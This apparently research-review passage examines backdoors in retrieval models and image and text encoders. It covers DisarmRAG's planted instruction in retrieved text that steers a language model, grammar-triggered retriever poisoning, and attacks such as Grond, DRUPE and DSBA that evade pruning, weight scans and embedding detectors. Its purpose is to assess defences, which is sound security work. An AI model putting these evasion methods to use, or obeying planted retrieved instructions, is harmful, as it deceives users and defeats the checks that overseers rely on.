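VenomRACG did not lower the retriever's scores on ordinary requests. Li and colleagues measured mean reciprocal rank, which gives a request 1 point if the correct snippet comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and averages the points. The backdoored retrievers scored 0.657 to 0.669 on requests without the trigger, while the clean one scored 0.614.

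In *DisarmRAG*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) made a much narrower change by editing a retriever's weights directly so that a few chosen questions return a planted instruction telling the language model to rely on the retrieved text. Planted false passages then supply the wrong answer. The attack contradicts the assumption that tampering with a model noticeably harms its general performance.

The researchers tested the edited retrievers on BEIR, a benchmark that combines many retrieval datasets. The table shows how the scores changed, in points on a scale of 0 to 100, as the researchers targeted more questions. The scores are NDCG@100, which counts relevant documents among the first 100 results and weights those near the top more heavily. The last column shows how often GPT-4o mini gave the attacker's answer to the targeted questions from Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries.

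| Targeted questions | Natural Questions (33.32 before the edit) | HotpotQA (52.89) | MS MARCO (26.93) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.23 | −0.26 | −0.37 | 94% |
| 5 | −0.45 | −2.16 | −0.62 | 90% |
| 10 | −0.60 | −3.22 | −0.72 | 84% |
| 20 | −1.05 | −4.29 | −2.29 | 82% |
| 25 | −1.36 | −4.64 | −2.62 | 78% |

Dai and colleagues describe the differences after a single-question edit as within 1%. This is roughly right for the three datasets in the table, but some changes are larger in their full results, which cover thirteen datasets. Mean reciprocal rank fell by 2 points on one dataset and rose by almost 3 on another. When they edited a different retriever, GTE, the share of relevant documents it found in the first 100 results on Natural Questions fell by 3.5 points.

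These changes would be visible to someone who had the original retriever's scores and expected an identical copy. But people often download a variant because it is meant to differ from the original. Dai and colleagues count more than 350 fine-tuned versions of one popular encoder, BGE-M3, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. An attacker can present an edited retriever as a version for Korean or for legal documents, and users would then expect its general scores to change by a few points.

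The same problem makes larger changes hard to interpret. An earlier retriever backdoor, TrojanRAG, raised NDCG@100 on Natural Questions by 7 points and lowered it on HotpotQA and MS MARCO by about 4. Dai and colleagues regard this pattern as a sign of poisoning, but fine-tuning a clean retriever on Natural Questions could produce it too.

### Why an average hides a few altered questions

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions and a clean retriever finds the right document for 8,000 of them, including five that an attacker has targeted. If the backdoored version fails on all five and is otherwise identical, the change in accuracy is

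5 / 10,000 = 0.05 percentage points

so the score falls from 80.00% to 79.95%. The standard error of an 80% score on 10,000 questions is 0.4 points, eight times as large. The backdoor works every time, and the average barely moves.

The drops Dai and colleagues measured must therefore come mostly from the edit's side effects on questions the attacker didn't target. Five failed questions could lower an average by 2.16 points only if the test had fewer than about 230 questions, and HotpotQA's test set is far larger. A more precise edit would have smaller side effects and could leave the backdoor just as strong.

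The benchmark may not contain the targeted questions. If a tester draws 10,000 questions at random from a million that users might ask, each targeted question has a 1% chance of being included, and the chance of including at least one of the five is about 5%. Close paraphrases also activate the DisarmRAG backdoor, which somewhat raises the chance that the test triggers it.

A public benchmark can miss a backdoor even if one of its questions contains the trigger, because its documents don't include the attacker's instruction, false passages or insecure code, so the retriever has nothing harmful to return. A benchmark can measure the effect of a backdoor that pushes genuine documents down the rankings, like the one Xu and colleagues built, but the effect may be small. Their trigger, "author", appeared in only 0.8% of TriviaQA questions. It lowered F1 on those questions by about 26 points, which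 would lower the overall average by 0.2 points.

A tester who has the original retriever can do better by comparing results question by question. If the two retrievers are supposed to be identical, five changed rankings are easy to find. If one has been legitimately fine-tuned, those five would be hard to pick out among many harmless changes.

Benchmarks can still catch careless tampering. When Dai and colleagues trained the retriever directly to link a question to the planted instruction, without the measures that keep the edit narrow, the share of relevant documents in the first 100 results fell by 77 points on one dataset. A good score rules out damage on this scale but is not evidence that a retriever has no backdoor.

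### Grammar errors and hard negatives

Long and colleagues' backdoor responds to 27 types of error that users make by accident, including wrong verb forms and missing articles. The attack altered 20% of the retriever's training examples and planted passages equal to 0.048% of the collection. Across five question sets, the retriever returned at least one planted passage in the top five for between 9% and 52% of questions with errors. For error-free questions, the share with a correct passage in the top five stayed within about one percentage point of the clean retriever's.

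A benchmark of well-written questions never activates this backdoor. Adding realistic mistakes to the questions would activate it, even if the tester knew nothing about the attack. The results would be hard to interpret, though, because mistakes can lower a clean retriever's accuracy too, and Long and colleagues do not report how large that drop is for the clean version of their main retriever. They do compare clean and backdoored versions of another retriever, Contriever. On questions with errors, planted passages reached the top five for 1.56% of questions with the clean version and 8.86% with the backdoored one.

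The researchers also found that training with hard negatives, a common way to improve retrievers, made the backdoor stronger. Hard negatives are passages that resemble the question but don't answer it, and training can use them in addition to wrong passages from the same batch. On the WebQuestions dataset, 3.45% of questions with errors returned a planted passage in the top five when all the wrong passages came from the batch. The rate was 59.94% when training used almost the same number of wrong passages but all were hard negatives.

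Long and colleagues attribute this to other altered examples in the batch. When an ungrammatical passage serves as a wrong answer to an ungrammatical question, training pushes the two apart, which works against the backdoor. Hard negatives come mostly from clean text and don't have this effect. To test this explanation, the researchers mixed the two kinds of wrong answers about equally and then excluded altered passages from them. The success rate rose from 10.33% to 50.10%, which supports the explanation. Without any hard negatives, the same change raised it only from 3.45% to 8.42%, so hard negatives probably also strengthen the backdoor in some other way.

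Hard negatives also made the attack less stealthy. The retriever trained only on them returned planted passages for 14.47% of error-free questions, compared with 0.10% for the one trained only on batch passages. But it also found a correct passage for more of these questions (60% instead of 51%), so a user who looked only at accuracy would have preferred it.

Long and colleagues' attacker supplies poisoned data but does not control the training method or the weights. A reputable publisher who trains on a contaminated dataset could therefore release a backdoored retriever without knowing it, although altering a fifth of the data would be difficult in practice.

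### Filtering text and rewriting questions

Text filters did little against either of these attacks. Long and colleagues scored passages by the probability a language model assigned to their wording, and separately by the length of their embedding vectors. On both measures, the planted passages overlapped with ordinary Wikipedia text. Dai and colleagues tried similar checks on retrieved documents, including one that combined several measures of fluency and word choice, and the attack still succeeded for 89% of targeted questions. Their planted instruction is a normal English sentence, so filters that look for garbled text do not detect it.

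TrustRAG, a defence that clusters the retrieved documents and discards suspicious ones, did better at first, reducing the average success rate to 21.83%. The researchers then adapted the attack by rewording the planted instruction, and the rate went back up to 71.67%.

Paraphrasing the user's question before the search worked against Long and colleagues' attack but not against DisarmRAG. In a smaller version of Long and colleagues' test, 6.59% of questions with grammar errors returned a planted passage in the top five. After ChatGPT paraphrased the questions, only 0.10% did, about the same as for questions without errors. The researchers doubt that developers would adopt this defence unless they expected such an attack, and they note that paraphrasing can change a question's meaning. DisarmRAG still succeeded 81% to 85% of the time after paraphrasing, because it responds to a question's meaning,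 which paraphrasing usually preserves.

### Tests of the model itself

All of these filters examine documents or questions. The three groups did much less to examine the retrievers themselves, as the following table shows.

| Defence | VenomRACG | DisarmRAG | Grammar errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on documents | Tested | Tested | Tested |
| Scores on ordinary questions | Tested | Tested | Tested |
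| Rewriting questions | Not tested | Tested | Tested |
| Inspecting weights | Not tested | Tested | Not tested |
| Trigger inversion | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Repair | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

Dai and colleagues inspected weights in only one test, which assumed that the defender has the original retriever and knows which layers the attacker edited. They compared the singular values of the edited and original retrievers, which measure how strongly a layer's weight matrix amplifies its input in different directions, and found them almost identical. In both retrievers, for example, the 32 largest singular values accounted for 20% of the sum of the squared singular values.

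However, a third retriever, an official version of the original with further training on MS MARCO, also had the same 20%. If the measure doesn't detect ordinary fine-tuning, its failure to detect a small edit is weak evidence that the edit is undetectable. A defender with the original could subtract one set of weights from the other to see exactly where they differ. That would not prove bad intent, since legitimate fine-tuning changes weights too, but a publisher who claims to have retrained the whole model would have to explain why only a few layers changed. Dai and colleagues do not report this comparison.

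They also argue that trigger inversion would almost certainly fail because the backdoor responds to only a few questions, but they did not test this. The argument is plausible, since a search for one input change that affects many questions is unlikely to find a backdoor tied to the content of five. The argument is weaker for VenomRACG, where a single common word affects 6% to 8% of all requests, but nobody has tried trigger inversion there either.

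None of the three studies tests repair, which is a larger gap. Clean fine-tuning might overwrite a small edit like DisarmRAG's more easily than a backdoor learned over a full training run, but the studies provide no evidence either way.

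## Pruning, and backdoors spread across many neurons

The retriever studies so far have tested pruning only weakly, by removing weights close to zero. For image classifiers, researchers have developed several stronger methods that find and remove the neurons behind a backdoor. These methods worked against most attacks until Xu and Koffas (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, spread a backdoor across so many neurons that even a defender who knew the trigger could not prune it without harming the network.

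### Removing quiet neurons

*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) builds on the observation that backdoors tend to use neurons that are mostly inactive on clean inputs. The defender runs clean inputs through the network and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. The defender then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean data has dropped by a set amount (4% in the paper's tests). Fine-tuning on clean data afterwards restores some of the lost accuracy.

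They tried this on a face recognition network triggered by a pair of sunglasses, a spoken-digit recognition network triggered by a noise pattern, and a traffic-sign detector that misread signs with a sticky note on them. The table shows the attack success rates.

| Repair | Faces | Speech | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 77% | 99% |
| Pruning only | 0% | 13% | 35% |
| Clean fine-tuning only | 0% | 44% | 92% |
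| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 0% | 2% | 29% |

Fine-tuning alone did badly on traffic signs because training changes a neuron's weights only if some training input activates it. A backdoor neuron that is inactive on clean data therefore keeps its weights, but it is among the first neurons that pruning removes. The remaining 29% attack success rate is hard to interpret because any wrong label counted as a success, and a sticky note could make some signs harder for even a clean network to classify.

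The attack success rates fell sharply only after pruning removed 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell when this drop happens and has to keep pruning until clean accuracy suffers.

Liu and colleagues also designed a pruning-aware attack that makes clean and triggered inputs rely on the same neurons. This breaks the assumption that the backdoor's neurons are inactive on clean inputs. In face recognition, pruning had pushed clean accuracy below 23% by the time it weakened this backdoor. In speech recognition, pruning enough to lower attack success to 13% reduced accuracy by 55% instead of 4%.

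Fine-tuning was more useful against this attack because clean data activates the shared neurons. Pruning followed by fine-tuning cut the attack's success rate to 0% on faces and speech, and from 90% to 37% on traffic signs. The researchers tested only convolutional networks and could not rule out a backdoor that survives both steps.

### Three ways to find suspect neurons

Later methods use signs other than inactivity to find backdoor neurons. Most tests of these methods used ResNet-18, a standard image network, and CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In such networks, a neuron usually means a channel, which detects one pattern across the whole image.

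Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, disturb the network instead of its input. Their method, ANP, multiplies each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, where δ and ξ are between −ε and ε. It chooses δ and ξ to cause as much error as possible on clean images. With the same ε, two backdoored networks made more errors than a clean one, and most of their errors gave the attacker's label, even though none of the images contained a trigger.

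To find the neurons responsible, ANP gives each one a mask between 0 and 1 that scales its weights. It then searches for masks that minimise

α · L(masked network) + (1 − α) · L(masked network under the worst disturbance)

where L is the classification error on clean images and α sets the balance between the two terms. Neurons whose masks end up near zero are removed. ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so 500 labelled images are enough to set the masks.

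CLP, the method of Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, needs no images at all. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. A small trigger that flips the network's answer should need channels with a high constant. The exact value is hard to compute, but for channel k in layer l the weights give an upper limit:

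s(w_k) × s(W₁) × … × s(W_{l−1})

Here w_k is the channel's weights, W₁ to W_{l−1} are the weights of the earlier layers, and s is the largest factor by which a set of weights can stretch a vector. Channels in the same layer share all the factors except the first, so CLP compares only s(w_k). It removes every channel whose value is more than u standard deviations above the layer's average, with u = 3 on CIFAR-10. The procedure took under three seconds on an ordinary processor.

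*Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) describes RNP, which first trains the network to misclassify clean images until it does no better than guessing. This damages the neurons that handle ordinary features but largely spares the backdoor's. The defender then tries to recover the lost accuracy on the same images by only scaling down whole filters, the groups of weights that produce each channel. Filters whose scale falls close to zero are likely to belong to the backdoor, and the defender removes them from the original network.

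Each group reported large reductions in attack success on CIFAR-10:

| Method | Clean data needed | Attacks tested | Average success before | Average success after | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANP | 500 images | 6 | 97.6% | 1.2% | 1.5 points |
| CLP | None | 7 | 98.7% | 2.8% | 0.7 points |
| RNP | 500 images | 12 | 96.3% | 5.0% | 1.4 points |

Each group chose its own attacks, so the rows can't be used to rank the defenses. On the twelve attacks used to test RNP, their average success rate was 14% after ANP and 56% after Fine-Pruning.

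These results also support the idea that an ordinary backdoor is concentrated in a small number of neurons. RNP removed between 28 and 155 neurons per network, or 0.6% to 3.2% of ResNet-18. It also worked fairly well against two attacks that Li and colleagues designed to hide backdoor neurons from it, leaving attack success rates of 13% and 18%. They found it less reliable when the attacker had poisoned 1% or less of the training data. When RNP was given 5,000 clean images instead of 500, clean accuracy fell below 30% for some attacks, probably because it began to remove neurons that the network needed.

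Published figures for a pruning method are a poor guide to the results a user will get. Four groups tested Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 against BadNets, a simple attack that uses a fixed patch as its trigger. After pruning, the attack still succeeded 3% of the time in tests by Zheng and colleagues, 5% in those by Wu and Wang, 15% in those by Li and colleagues and 72% in those by Xu and Koffas. With CLP, another pruning method, BadNets succeeded 1% of the time in tests by CLP's developers and 49% in those by Xu and Koffas. The groups used different settings and amounts of data, which evidently affect the results a great deal.

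### Measuring which neurons respond to the trigger

CLP's developers needed a way to check that their measure finds the right channels. They trained a network with a known backdoor and defined the trigger-activated change (TAC) of channel k in layer l as

TAC = (1/|D|) Σ ‖F(x) − F(x′)‖

where F(x) is the channel's output for a clean image x, x′ is the same image with the trigger, and the sum runs over all images in a test set D. If the trigger changes a channel's output by 3 on one image and by 2 on another, its TAC over those two images is 2.5. The measure averages the size of each change, so changes in opposite directions do not cancel out.

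A channel with a high TAC reacts strongly to the trigger. Computing TAC requires the trigger, which a defender does not have, so researchers can use it to analyse a backdoor they built, but a user cannot use it to repair a downloaded model. Zheng and colleagues found that, for a BadNets backdoor, channels with a high TAC usually also had a high Lipschitz bound, and CLP uses this bound as a substitute. The relationship may not hold if the attacker knows about CLP.

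### Twelve attacks and nine repairs

Xu and Koffas tested twelve existing attacks against seventeen defences. Nine of the defences were repairs: Fine-Pruning, ANP, CLP, RNP and five kinds of fine-tuning. Many of the attacks were built to pass other checks, either by using a trigger people can't see or by making the activations of triggered images similar to those of clean ones.

For each of the twelve attacks on CIFAR-10, at least one repair pushed the success rate below 60%, the level at which the researchers considered an attack defeated. *Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (2026), a study of how visible different backdoors are, also notes that many attacks with hidden triggers or inconspicuous activations still fail against CLP. A backdoor hidden from input filters and embedding scans may therefore still be detectable in the weights.

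"At least one repair" is a generous standard, because a defender has to choose a repair without knowing the attack. CLP nearly eliminated Blend, an attack that mixes a faint pattern into the whole image, but two of the fine-tuning methods left its success rate at 100%. FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that corrects unusually large weights, worked fairly well against all twelve attacks. It left ten with success rates below 6% and the other two with 22% and 24%, and it never reduced clean accuracy by more than three points.

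To find out why the repairs worked, the researchers removed the neurons with the highest TAC from networks carrying ten of the attacks. For every attack, they found a cut-off that removed most of the backdoor while keeping clean accuracy high. The backdoors were hard to see in images or activations, but each depended on a few prominent neurons.

The results were less encouraging on a larger task, 200 classes from ImageNet, where the researchers tried only three of the repairs. The AdvDoor attack still succeeded at least 61% of the time after each repair. After FT-SAM it succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 1% on CIFAR-10. FT-SAM's default settings had cut clean accuracy to 46.5% on this task, so the researchers shortened the training. They argue that this didn't weaken the repair, but their evidence comes from CIFAR-10.

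### A backdoor without prominent neurons

Xu and Koffas then built Grond, an attack that violates the assumption these repairs share by spreading the backdoor's effect across many neurons so that none stands out. The table compares its success rates on CIFAR-10 with those of four earlier attacks. WaNet slightly distorts the image, Adap-blend keeps triggered activations close to clean ones, and Narcissus leaves all the training labels correct.

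| Attack | No repair | Average after four pruning methods | Average after five fine-tuning methods | After the most effective repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 33.90% | 29.81% | 1.06% |
| WaNet | 99.37% | 2.59% | 1.55% | 0.04% |
| Adap-blend | 99.67% | 66.10% | 33.34% | 1.19% |
| Narcissus | 99.64% | 84.53% | 64.19% | 23.98% |
| Grond | 98.04% | 91.71% | 93.44% | 80.07% |

The last column matters most, because a high average can hide one repair that works. No repair worked against Grond. FT-SAM did best, but the attack still succeeded four times out of five, while clean accuracy stayed at 92%.

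An invented example shows why a method like CLP has trouble with backdoors spread across many channels. Suppose a layer has 512 channels whose sensitivities average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a backdoor raises one channel's sensitivity to 2, it is far above the removal threshold of about 1.33. If the same total increase is split evenly among 100 channels, each rises by only 0.01, a tenth of the normal variation, which is too little for the threshold to detect. Lowering the threshold would remove clean channels along with the backdoor's. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, warns more generally that distributed changes can evade scans of the weights.

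The strongest evidence that Grond is spread across many neurons comes from a test in which the researchers gave the defence the real trigger. They removed the neurons with the highest TAC, as they had for the earlier attacks, but this time clean accuracy fell too. A defence that has to guess which neurons matter is unlikely to do better. They also added noise to the weights, because ANP relies on backdoored networks being unusually fragile. At the highest noise level, accuracy fell from 94% to 84% for the Grond network and from 95% to 82% for a clean one, so the backdoored network was, if anything, slightly sturdier.

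Spreading the backdoor across many neurons accounts for much of this resistance. With another network design, FT-SAM cut the success rate to 2% without the spreading, but only to 92% with it. Spreading also helped several older attacks survive ANP, including BadNets, though it did little for WaNet. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) reports another image-classifier backdoor, besides Grond, that kept a high success rate after every defence its developers tried.

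Grond doesn't survive every repair. The researchers tested two versions of it on four more network designs, using three of the strongest repairs. In 7 of the 24 combinations, the attack's success rate fell below 60%. On DenseNet121, FT-SAM reduced it to 17% for one version and 24% for the other. On InceptionNeXt-Tiny, FT-SAM reduced it to 2% for one version, but the other stayed at 90%. Small differences between attacks can evidently determine whether a repair works, and a user has no way to tell which case applies.

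Detectors did little better than the repairs. Neural Cleanse flagged 8 of 60 networks that contained Grond, and BTI-DBF, the best of the five model scanners that Xu and Koffas tried, flagged 11. They also tested IBD-PSC, an input filter that scales a network's parameters and checks whether its predictions stay consistent. It caught none of the triggered images at its normal threshold. But its AUROC was 6% and 11% in two of the three settings, so a defender who suspected this attack could have reversed the scores to separate triggered images from clean ones well.

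### What changes in a text encoder

All of this evidence comes from image classifiers, most of them convolutional. Text retrievers such as E5 and Contriever are transformers, which use attention heads to combine information from different words. Xu and Koffas put Grond into several image transformers, and its success rate stayed between 85% and nearly 100% after three kinds of fine-tuning. They did not report pruning any of these transformers. Some were also mediocre classifiers, including one that reached only 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 93% for ResNet-18, so they may not represent the well-trained models that people download.

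Pruning methods need changes before they can run on a transformer. CLP measures convolutional channels, which attention doesn't have. Xu and Koffas treated each attention head as one neuron, but a common base-size text encoder has only 144 heads, so removing one head is much cruder than removing one of 4,810 channels. CLP also folds a network's normalisation step into the weights. This works in ResNet-18 because that step is fixed after training, whereas a transformer recalculates its normalisation for every input.

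Retrievers also lack output classes, while ANP and RNP both need a classification error to raise or lower. A retriever's contrastive training loss could replace that error, since picking the right passage from a batch of 128 resembles choosing among 128 classes. But ANP's clearest sign of a backdoor, errors that concentrate on the attacker's label, may have no equivalent in a retriever. If the backdoor promotes a particular document, a disturbed retriever might return that document for clean questions. If the backdoor only pushes the right evidence down the ranking, the errors could look like those of any damaged retriever.

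It is also less clear that a text backdoor needs unusually sensitive neurons. In an image model, a channel that reacts strongly to a small patch is suspicious because the patch shouldn't change what the image shows. But a single word in a query often should change what a retriever returns. For example, "Who was the author of *Dracula*?" and "Who was the director of *Dracula*?" need different documents. A clean retriever must therefore respond strongly to some words, so even a backdoor that nobody tried to spread across many neurons might be hard to find by sensitivity alone.

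Researchers can use TAC to check directly whether a retriever's backdoor is concentrated in a few neurons. A researcher who planted the backdoor knows the trigger, so they can measure how much it changes each neuron's activation, subtract the change that the same word causes in a clean retriever, and remove the neurons with the largest difference. If the correct documents return to the top for triggered questions and clean rankings stay the same, the backdoor is concentrated, and adapting ANP or CLP is worth the effort. If clean rankings collapse before the backdoor is removed, as clean accuracy did with Grond, a user who doesn't know the trigger has little reason to expect pruning to work.

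## Scanning encoders, and backdoors that keep embeddings ordinary

A user can look for a backdoor in the embeddings a network produces rather than in its weights. This works well against early encoder backdoors such as BadEncoder, which map triggered inputs to one small region, away from normal ones. Later attacks keep triggered embeddings among the clean ones, so several scanners and filters miss them. Some newer detectors check whether an embedding fits the input it came from, which is harder for an attacker to fake.

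### Why early backdoors were visible

BadEncoder, the attack by Jia and colleagues, gives every triggered image nearly the same embedding as a target the attacker chose, such as a photo of a truck. A classifier built on the encoder then labels all triggered images as trucks. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) measured the strength of this effect in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* by calculating the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images.

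| Encoder | Images without trigger | Images with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Backdoored | 0.24 | 0.99 |

Adding the same patch to every image makes the embeddings slightly more similar in a clean encoder, but in a backdoored one it makes those of cats, ships and trucks almost identical. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) plotted BadEncoder's embeddings in two dimensions and found the triggered images so far from the rest that any clustering method could pick them out.

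A user with only a checkpoint has no triggered images to plot. The user can instead build a classifier on the encoder and scan that, but Feng and colleagues show that the result depends on the classifier's task. Their backdoored encoder's target was a photo of the digit one. Neural Cleanse gave a digit classifier built on this encoder an anomaly index of 2.18, just above the alarm threshold of 2. On the same encoder, the index was only 1.23 for a classifier of everyday objects and 1.49 for a classifier of traffic signs, because neither had a class for the target.

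### How DECREE scans an encoder

DECREE, a scanner from Feng and colleagues, applies trigger inversion to the encoder itself, searching for a small change to the input that makes the embeddings of unrelated images very similar. It needs no labels and no knowledge of the attack's target.

The defender starts with a set of ordinary images, 1,000 in most of the tests. DECREE blends the same pattern t into each image x through a mask m, whose values run from 0 (keep the original pixel) to 1 (replace it):

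x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · t

The paper prints m and 1 − m the other way round, but only this version fits the aim of making the mask small. DECREE passes the altered images through the encoder and calculates the average cosine similarity between their embeddings. It then adjusts the pattern and mask to find the smallest mask that keeps this average above 0.99.

In its last step, DECREE adds up the mask's values and divides the sum by the largest total an input image could have. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a mask with a total of 172 scores 172 / 3,072 = 0.056. DECREE flags any encoder that scores below 0.1 as backdoored. A clean encoder spreads image embeddings out and has no region that attracts them, so only a large alteration to the images can make the embeddings collapse together.

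DECREE runs its search once, whereas a classifier scan repeats the search for every label. DECREE took 15 to 20 seconds per encoder, while two classifier scanners took roughly 2 to 10 minutes, not counting the hour needed to train a classifier. It also worked with as few as 50 images, and with images from a different dataset than the encoder's training data.

### The test on 444 encoders

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored image encoders. Some were from CLIP, an OpenAI model that places images and captions in the same embedding space. DECREE caught 330 of the backdoored encoders and wrongly flagged two clean ones. The three it missed all had captions as targets. The researchers suggest that an attack with many target captions, such as "a photo of a truck" and "a good photo of a truck", clusters the embeddings of triggered images less tightly than an attack with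 a single target image.

The test set favoured DECREE, though. The triggers were patches, and the researchers excluded backdoored encoders whose attack was weak, requiring a success rate of at least 99% for image targets. When they tried three other attacks, DECREE detected CorruptEncoder, which scored about 0.08, but missed SSLBackdoor and CTRL, which both scored around 0.23. Missing SSLBackdoor may matter little, because it succeeded less than 10% of the time. CTRL spreads a faint trigger over the whole image, which a search for a small patch is unlikely to find.

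DECREE also can't search for text triggers. Its optimization relies on changing the input gradually, which works for pixels but not directly for words, because words are discrete.

### DECREE's own adaptive attack

Feng and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack that discourages triggered embeddings from becoming too similar. They trained ten encoders at each of three strengths, and the table shows the averages.

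| Strength of evasion | Accuracy on clean images | Attack success rate | DECREE score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2% | 99.7% | 0.056 | Yes |
| Low | 73.0% | 93.6% | 0.084 | Yes |
| Medium | 72.5% | 69.9% | 0.140 | No |
| High | 72.1% | 31.0% | 0.276 | No |

The researchers conclude that an attacker can't easily evade DECREE and keep a high success rate. The table only partly supports this. If the figures change smoothly between low and medium strength, the attack would still succeed about 87% of the time when the score reaches 0.1. Even a 70% success rate would be serious in a model that many people download.

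The attack also worked against itself, because it pulled all triggered images towards one target while pushing them away from each other. These goals conflict less than they seem to. Two embeddings that each have a cosine similarity of c with a target can have a similarity with each other as low as

2c² − 1

which is 0.62 when c is 0.9. Triggered images can therefore sit close enough to the target's class to fool a classifier and still vary, as ordinary images of that class do.

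### Measuring how ordinary embeddings look

Later attacks keep triggered embeddings statistically close to clean ones. Researchers need to compare the full distributions to measure how close they are, because two sets of embeddings can have the same average and still be very different.

The Wasserstein distance is one such measure. It is the smallest average distance that the points of one group must travel to land on the points of the other. For two groups of n points each,

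W = minimum over pairings of (1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − yᵢ‖

where each xᵢ has its own partner yᵢ. Suppose three clean embeddings lie on a line at 1, 5 and 9.

| Triggered embeddings | Average | Distances to move | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5, 5 | 5 | 4, 0, 4 | 2.67 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5 | 1, 0, 1 | 0.67 |
| 21, 21, 21 | 21 | 20, 16, 12 | 16 |

The last row resembles BadEncoder, with a tight cluster far from the clean points. The first row is also a tight cluster, but a comparison of averages would miss it because its average and the clean group's are both 5. Only the middle row is close to the clean group in both position and spread.

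In *Invisible Backdoor Attack against Self-supervised Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) use the Wasserstein distance, among other measures, to keep triggered images close to the originals. A small distance doesn't prove that a detector will fail, because the detector may rely on a property that the distance doesn't capture. The distance also doesn't show which clean input each triggered input came from.

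### DRUPE, INACTIVE and DSBA against detectors

DRUPE (2024) is the clearest test of hidden embeddings because, like BadEncoder, it uses a visible patch as its trigger. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, DECREE flagged the BadEncoder model but not the DRUPE one. ASSET, which uses a small clean dataset to separate poisoned images from clean ones, did worse on DRUPE, with an AUROC of 85.8% compared with 97.8% on BadEncoder. It still caught 94.7% of DRUPE's triggered images but wrongly flagged 27.6% of clean ones.

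Zhang and colleagues' attack, INACTIVE, also makes the trigger hard for people to see. They report an average attack success rate of 99.09% and write that it bypasses DECREE, ASSET, Neural Cleanse, STRIP, Beatrix and Grad-CAM. Beatrix looks for anomalies in an input's internal features. Grad-CAM draws a heatmap of the pixels that most affect a prediction, which can expose a small trigger patch.

*DSBA* (Wang, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack whose trigger changes from image to image. The attack succeeded between 93% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on the dataset. The researchers tried five detectors on it.

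| Detector | Sign of a backdoor | Result on DSBA |
|---|---|---|
| DECREE | Score below 0.1 | 0.15 to 0.36 for encoders trained on CIFAR-10 |
| Neural Cleanse | Anomaly index above 2 | 1.05 to 1.36 for encoders trained on CIFAR-10 |
| Beatrix | Unusual features | 48% accuracy on STL-10, compared with 97% on BadEncoder |
| STRIP | Low entropy when images are blended | Clean and triggered images overlap almost completely |
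| Grad-CAM | Heatmap differs from a clean model's | Heatmaps look similar |

Beatrix provides the strongest evidence because it detected BadEncoder in the same test. On the STL-10 images, it caught 493 of 499 triggered images from BadEncoder but only 4 of 497 from DSBA. It flagged 4.4% of clean images (22 of 502) but only 0.8% of DSBA's triggered ones, so the triggered images looked, if anything, slightly more ordinary than the clean ones. The DSBA paper compares Beatrix's accuracy with random guessing, but this difference shows that the errors were not random.

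The other results are weaker evidence about hidden embeddings. Neural Cleanse had already missed BadEncoder in Jia and colleagues' tests, so its failure to detect DSBA proves little. DECREE searches for one small pattern that works on every image. DSBA doesn't have one, so DECREE might have missed it even if the triggered embeddings had formed an obvious cluster.

DSBA also tests its attack without hidden embeddings and finds that the success rate and image quality barely change. But it doesn't report detector results for that version, so it isn't clear how much of the evasion comes from the embeddings and how much from the trigger.

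An attack's reported strength can also depend on who tests it. In the DSBA experiments, IMPERATIVE, which appears to be an earlier version of INACTIVE, succeeded 71% to 87% of the time, well below the 99% that INACTIVE's developers report.

### AMDET and text encoders

The detectors described so far examine image encoders. AMDET, from *Assimilation Matters* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), scans the text encoders of CLIP and two related models, LongCLIP and SigLIP. These encoders turn a caption into an embedding and can serve as the text half of an image search system, so they are closer to text retrievers than the other encoders in this section.

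A text encoder produces a vector for each token in a sentence. These vectors differ in a clean sentence, but a trigger makes them much more alike, with an average cosine similarity of around 0.8. AMDET relies on this change. The researchers trace it to the encoder's attention, which goes mostly to a marker at the start of a clean sentence but shifts to the trigger when one is present. The trigger's meaning then overwhelms that of the other words.

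To search for such a trigger without trying every possible word, AMDET inserts an artificial vector after the start marker and optimizes it over 4,000 ordinary captions. It looks for a vector that does three things:

- makes the token vectors within each caption alike
- moves the caption's embedding far from its original position
- makes the suspect encoder disagree with an anchor, a related model that the defender trusts, such as the official CLIP

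The artificial vector doesn't have to match any real word. A scan took about five and a half minutes on one graphics card.

Wang and colleagues tested AMDET on 1,800 backdoored encoders and 1,800 clean ones that they had fine-tuned on image captions. They report an average F1 score of 89.90%. F1 has the same formula here as for answers in question answering, but P is the share of flagged encoders that have a backdoor, and R is the share of backdoored encoders that AMDET flags. The table shows the results for backdoors with text targets. The false-alarm rates are calculated from the published precision, assuming that each test used equal numbers of clean and backdoored encoders.

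| Encoder | Backdoored encoders caught | Clean encoders wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92% | 13% |
| LongCLIP | 98% | 13% |
| SigLIP | 80% | 0% |

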